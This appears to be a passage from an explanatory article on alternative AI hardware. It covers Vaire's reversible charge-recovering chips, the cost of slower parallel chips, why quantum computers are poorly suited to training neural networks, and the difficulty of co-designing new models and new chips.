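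The circuit must also reuse its charge. The British start-up Vaire puts a resonator on its chip, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The resonator supplies charge to the logic and recovers it for the next operation. To return the charge gradually, the logic must still hold the information about which wires it charged, so it can't have erased its inputs. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett worked out how to compute this way in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the result and runs the calculation backward, which returns everything else to its starting state. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), this takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation, but Bennett later found a way to do it faster with slightly more memory.

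In August 2025, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports a recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder, which means 29% less energy (1 − 1 ÷ 1.41), and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, or 44% less, with both circuits running at 500 million cycles per second. In May 2025 Vaire had said it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, including AI, but Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

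Those circuits are much simpler than an AI accelerator. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic on the company's first chip consisted of adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row. But a reversible chip can do exactly the same arithmetic as a GPU, so today's models could run on a large enough one without retraining. Such a chip would save little of the energy that a GPU spends on reading weights from HBM.

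Slow chips suit AI because many of them can share the work. If a chip runs at half speed and uses half as much energy per operation, its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips together do the original chip's work using half the power.

The extra chips would cost more than the power they save, at least at present prices. Servers and networks for a gigawatt of IT power cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion per year over five years. Halving the power would save about $0.4 billion per year on electricity and $1.2 billion per year on buildings and electrical equipment. Doubling the number of servers would cost more than three times what it saved. Slow chips could still be worthwhile if they were much cheaper than GPUs, or if a company had plenty of chips and no way to get more power.

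### Why quantum computers don't suit neural networks

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Describing the state of n qubits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, but measuring them gives only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel out so the measurement is likely to give a right one. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

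*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a single Nvidia A100 GPU with a quantum computer that might exist in a few decades. The quantum computer has 10,000 error-corrected qubits. Under the paper's assumptions, each requires about 1,900 physical qubits, or about 19 million in total.

| | Nvidia A100 | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Data in or out | 10,000 gigabits per second | 1 gigabit per second |
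| 16-bit operations | 195 trillion per second | 10,500 per second |

The weights of Llama 3 70B don't fit in 10,000 qubits, so a quantum computer of that size would have to load them again for every training step. At 8 bits per weight, each load would take over nine minutes, while an H100 reads them in 21 milliseconds. Loading the training data is a simpler problem, since loading all 15 trillion tokens once would take only about three days.

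The speed-ups are also too small. Many proposals for quantum machine learning build on Grover's algorithm, which searches a list of a million items in about a thousand steps. This speed-up is quadratic, because an ordinary computer needs the square of that number of steps. But the quantum computer takes far longer over each step. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that a custom chip made with the A100's technology could do 550 trillion operations per second, about 52 billion times as many as the quantum computer. The quantum computer therefore catches up only after 52 billion steps, which would take 58 days even if each step were a single operation.

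A neural network needs far more than one operation. If each step required running Llama 3 70B on one token, which takes 70 billion multiplications, the quantum computer would catch up after about 11 billion years. With a quartic speed-up, where the ordinary computer needs the fourth power of the number of steps, catching up would still take about 800 years. The comparison also assumes only one ordinary chip. Faster quantum hardware would shorten these times, but the gap is so large that training neural networks would also require a new algorithm.

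The strongest case for quantum computers is in problems with little input data, above all simulating nature, where they can have an exponential advantage. Hoefler and colleagues agree, and consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) gives the example of a quantum system cooling to a state that is stable against small changes. A quantum computer can find such a state efficiently, but an ordinary computer can't if a widely believed conjecture is true. A company could use the results of these simulations to train an ordinary neural network to predict the properties of new materials. GPUs or similar chips would still do the training, but the quantum computer would make AI more useful in science.

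Broad uses in chemistry and materials also require much better quantum computers. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) expects them to take between a billion and a trillion quantum operations, whereas recent demonstrations on an artificial problem took a few thousand. Competing methods on ordinary computers are improving too. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) describes a quantum simulation of a magnetic material that beat brute-force calculation, but researchers later reproduced the result on ordinary computers by making better use of the problem's structure.

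### Models for new chips and chips for new models

Hooker's hardware lottery holds back new chips as well as research ideas, because developers design models for the hardware they have and chip companies design hardware for existing models. Chen and colleagues add that models change within months while hardware takes years to develop, so a chip designed around today's models may be out of date by the time it is released.

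Extropic's work shows how hard it is to develop new models and chips that depend on each other. Its researchers need large models that suit pbits, but until large pbit chips exist, they have to simulate the chips on GPUs. These simulations limited the largest image model to about 50,000 pbits. Jelinčič and colleagues expect real chips to run 100 to 1,000 times faster, but few customers have a reason to pay for those chips without impressive models. The $75 million from the US government would help to build the first clusters, but it is less than 0.01% of AI capital spending in 2026.

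Changing the model also takes compute. Suppose a developer needs ten times as much GPU compute to train an equally good model for a new chip, which then runs it with a hundredth of the energy. The developer saves energy overall only if running the original model would have taken more than nine times as much energy as training it. If energy use is proportional to compute, Llama 3 70B would have to process about 400 trillion tokens to pass that threshold. A popular model might do so, but its developer would have to commit to the new chip before knowing whether the model would be popular or soon replaced by a better one.

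Normal Computing, a competing start-up, makes a similar objection to pbits, arguing that new hardware should run the models customers already have. Google's TPUs did so, and Vaire's approach could in principle. A company that trains its own models and designs its own chips could change both together, but Loihi 2 comes from a research laboratory and the pbit chips from a start-up, and neither has a leading language model to adapt.
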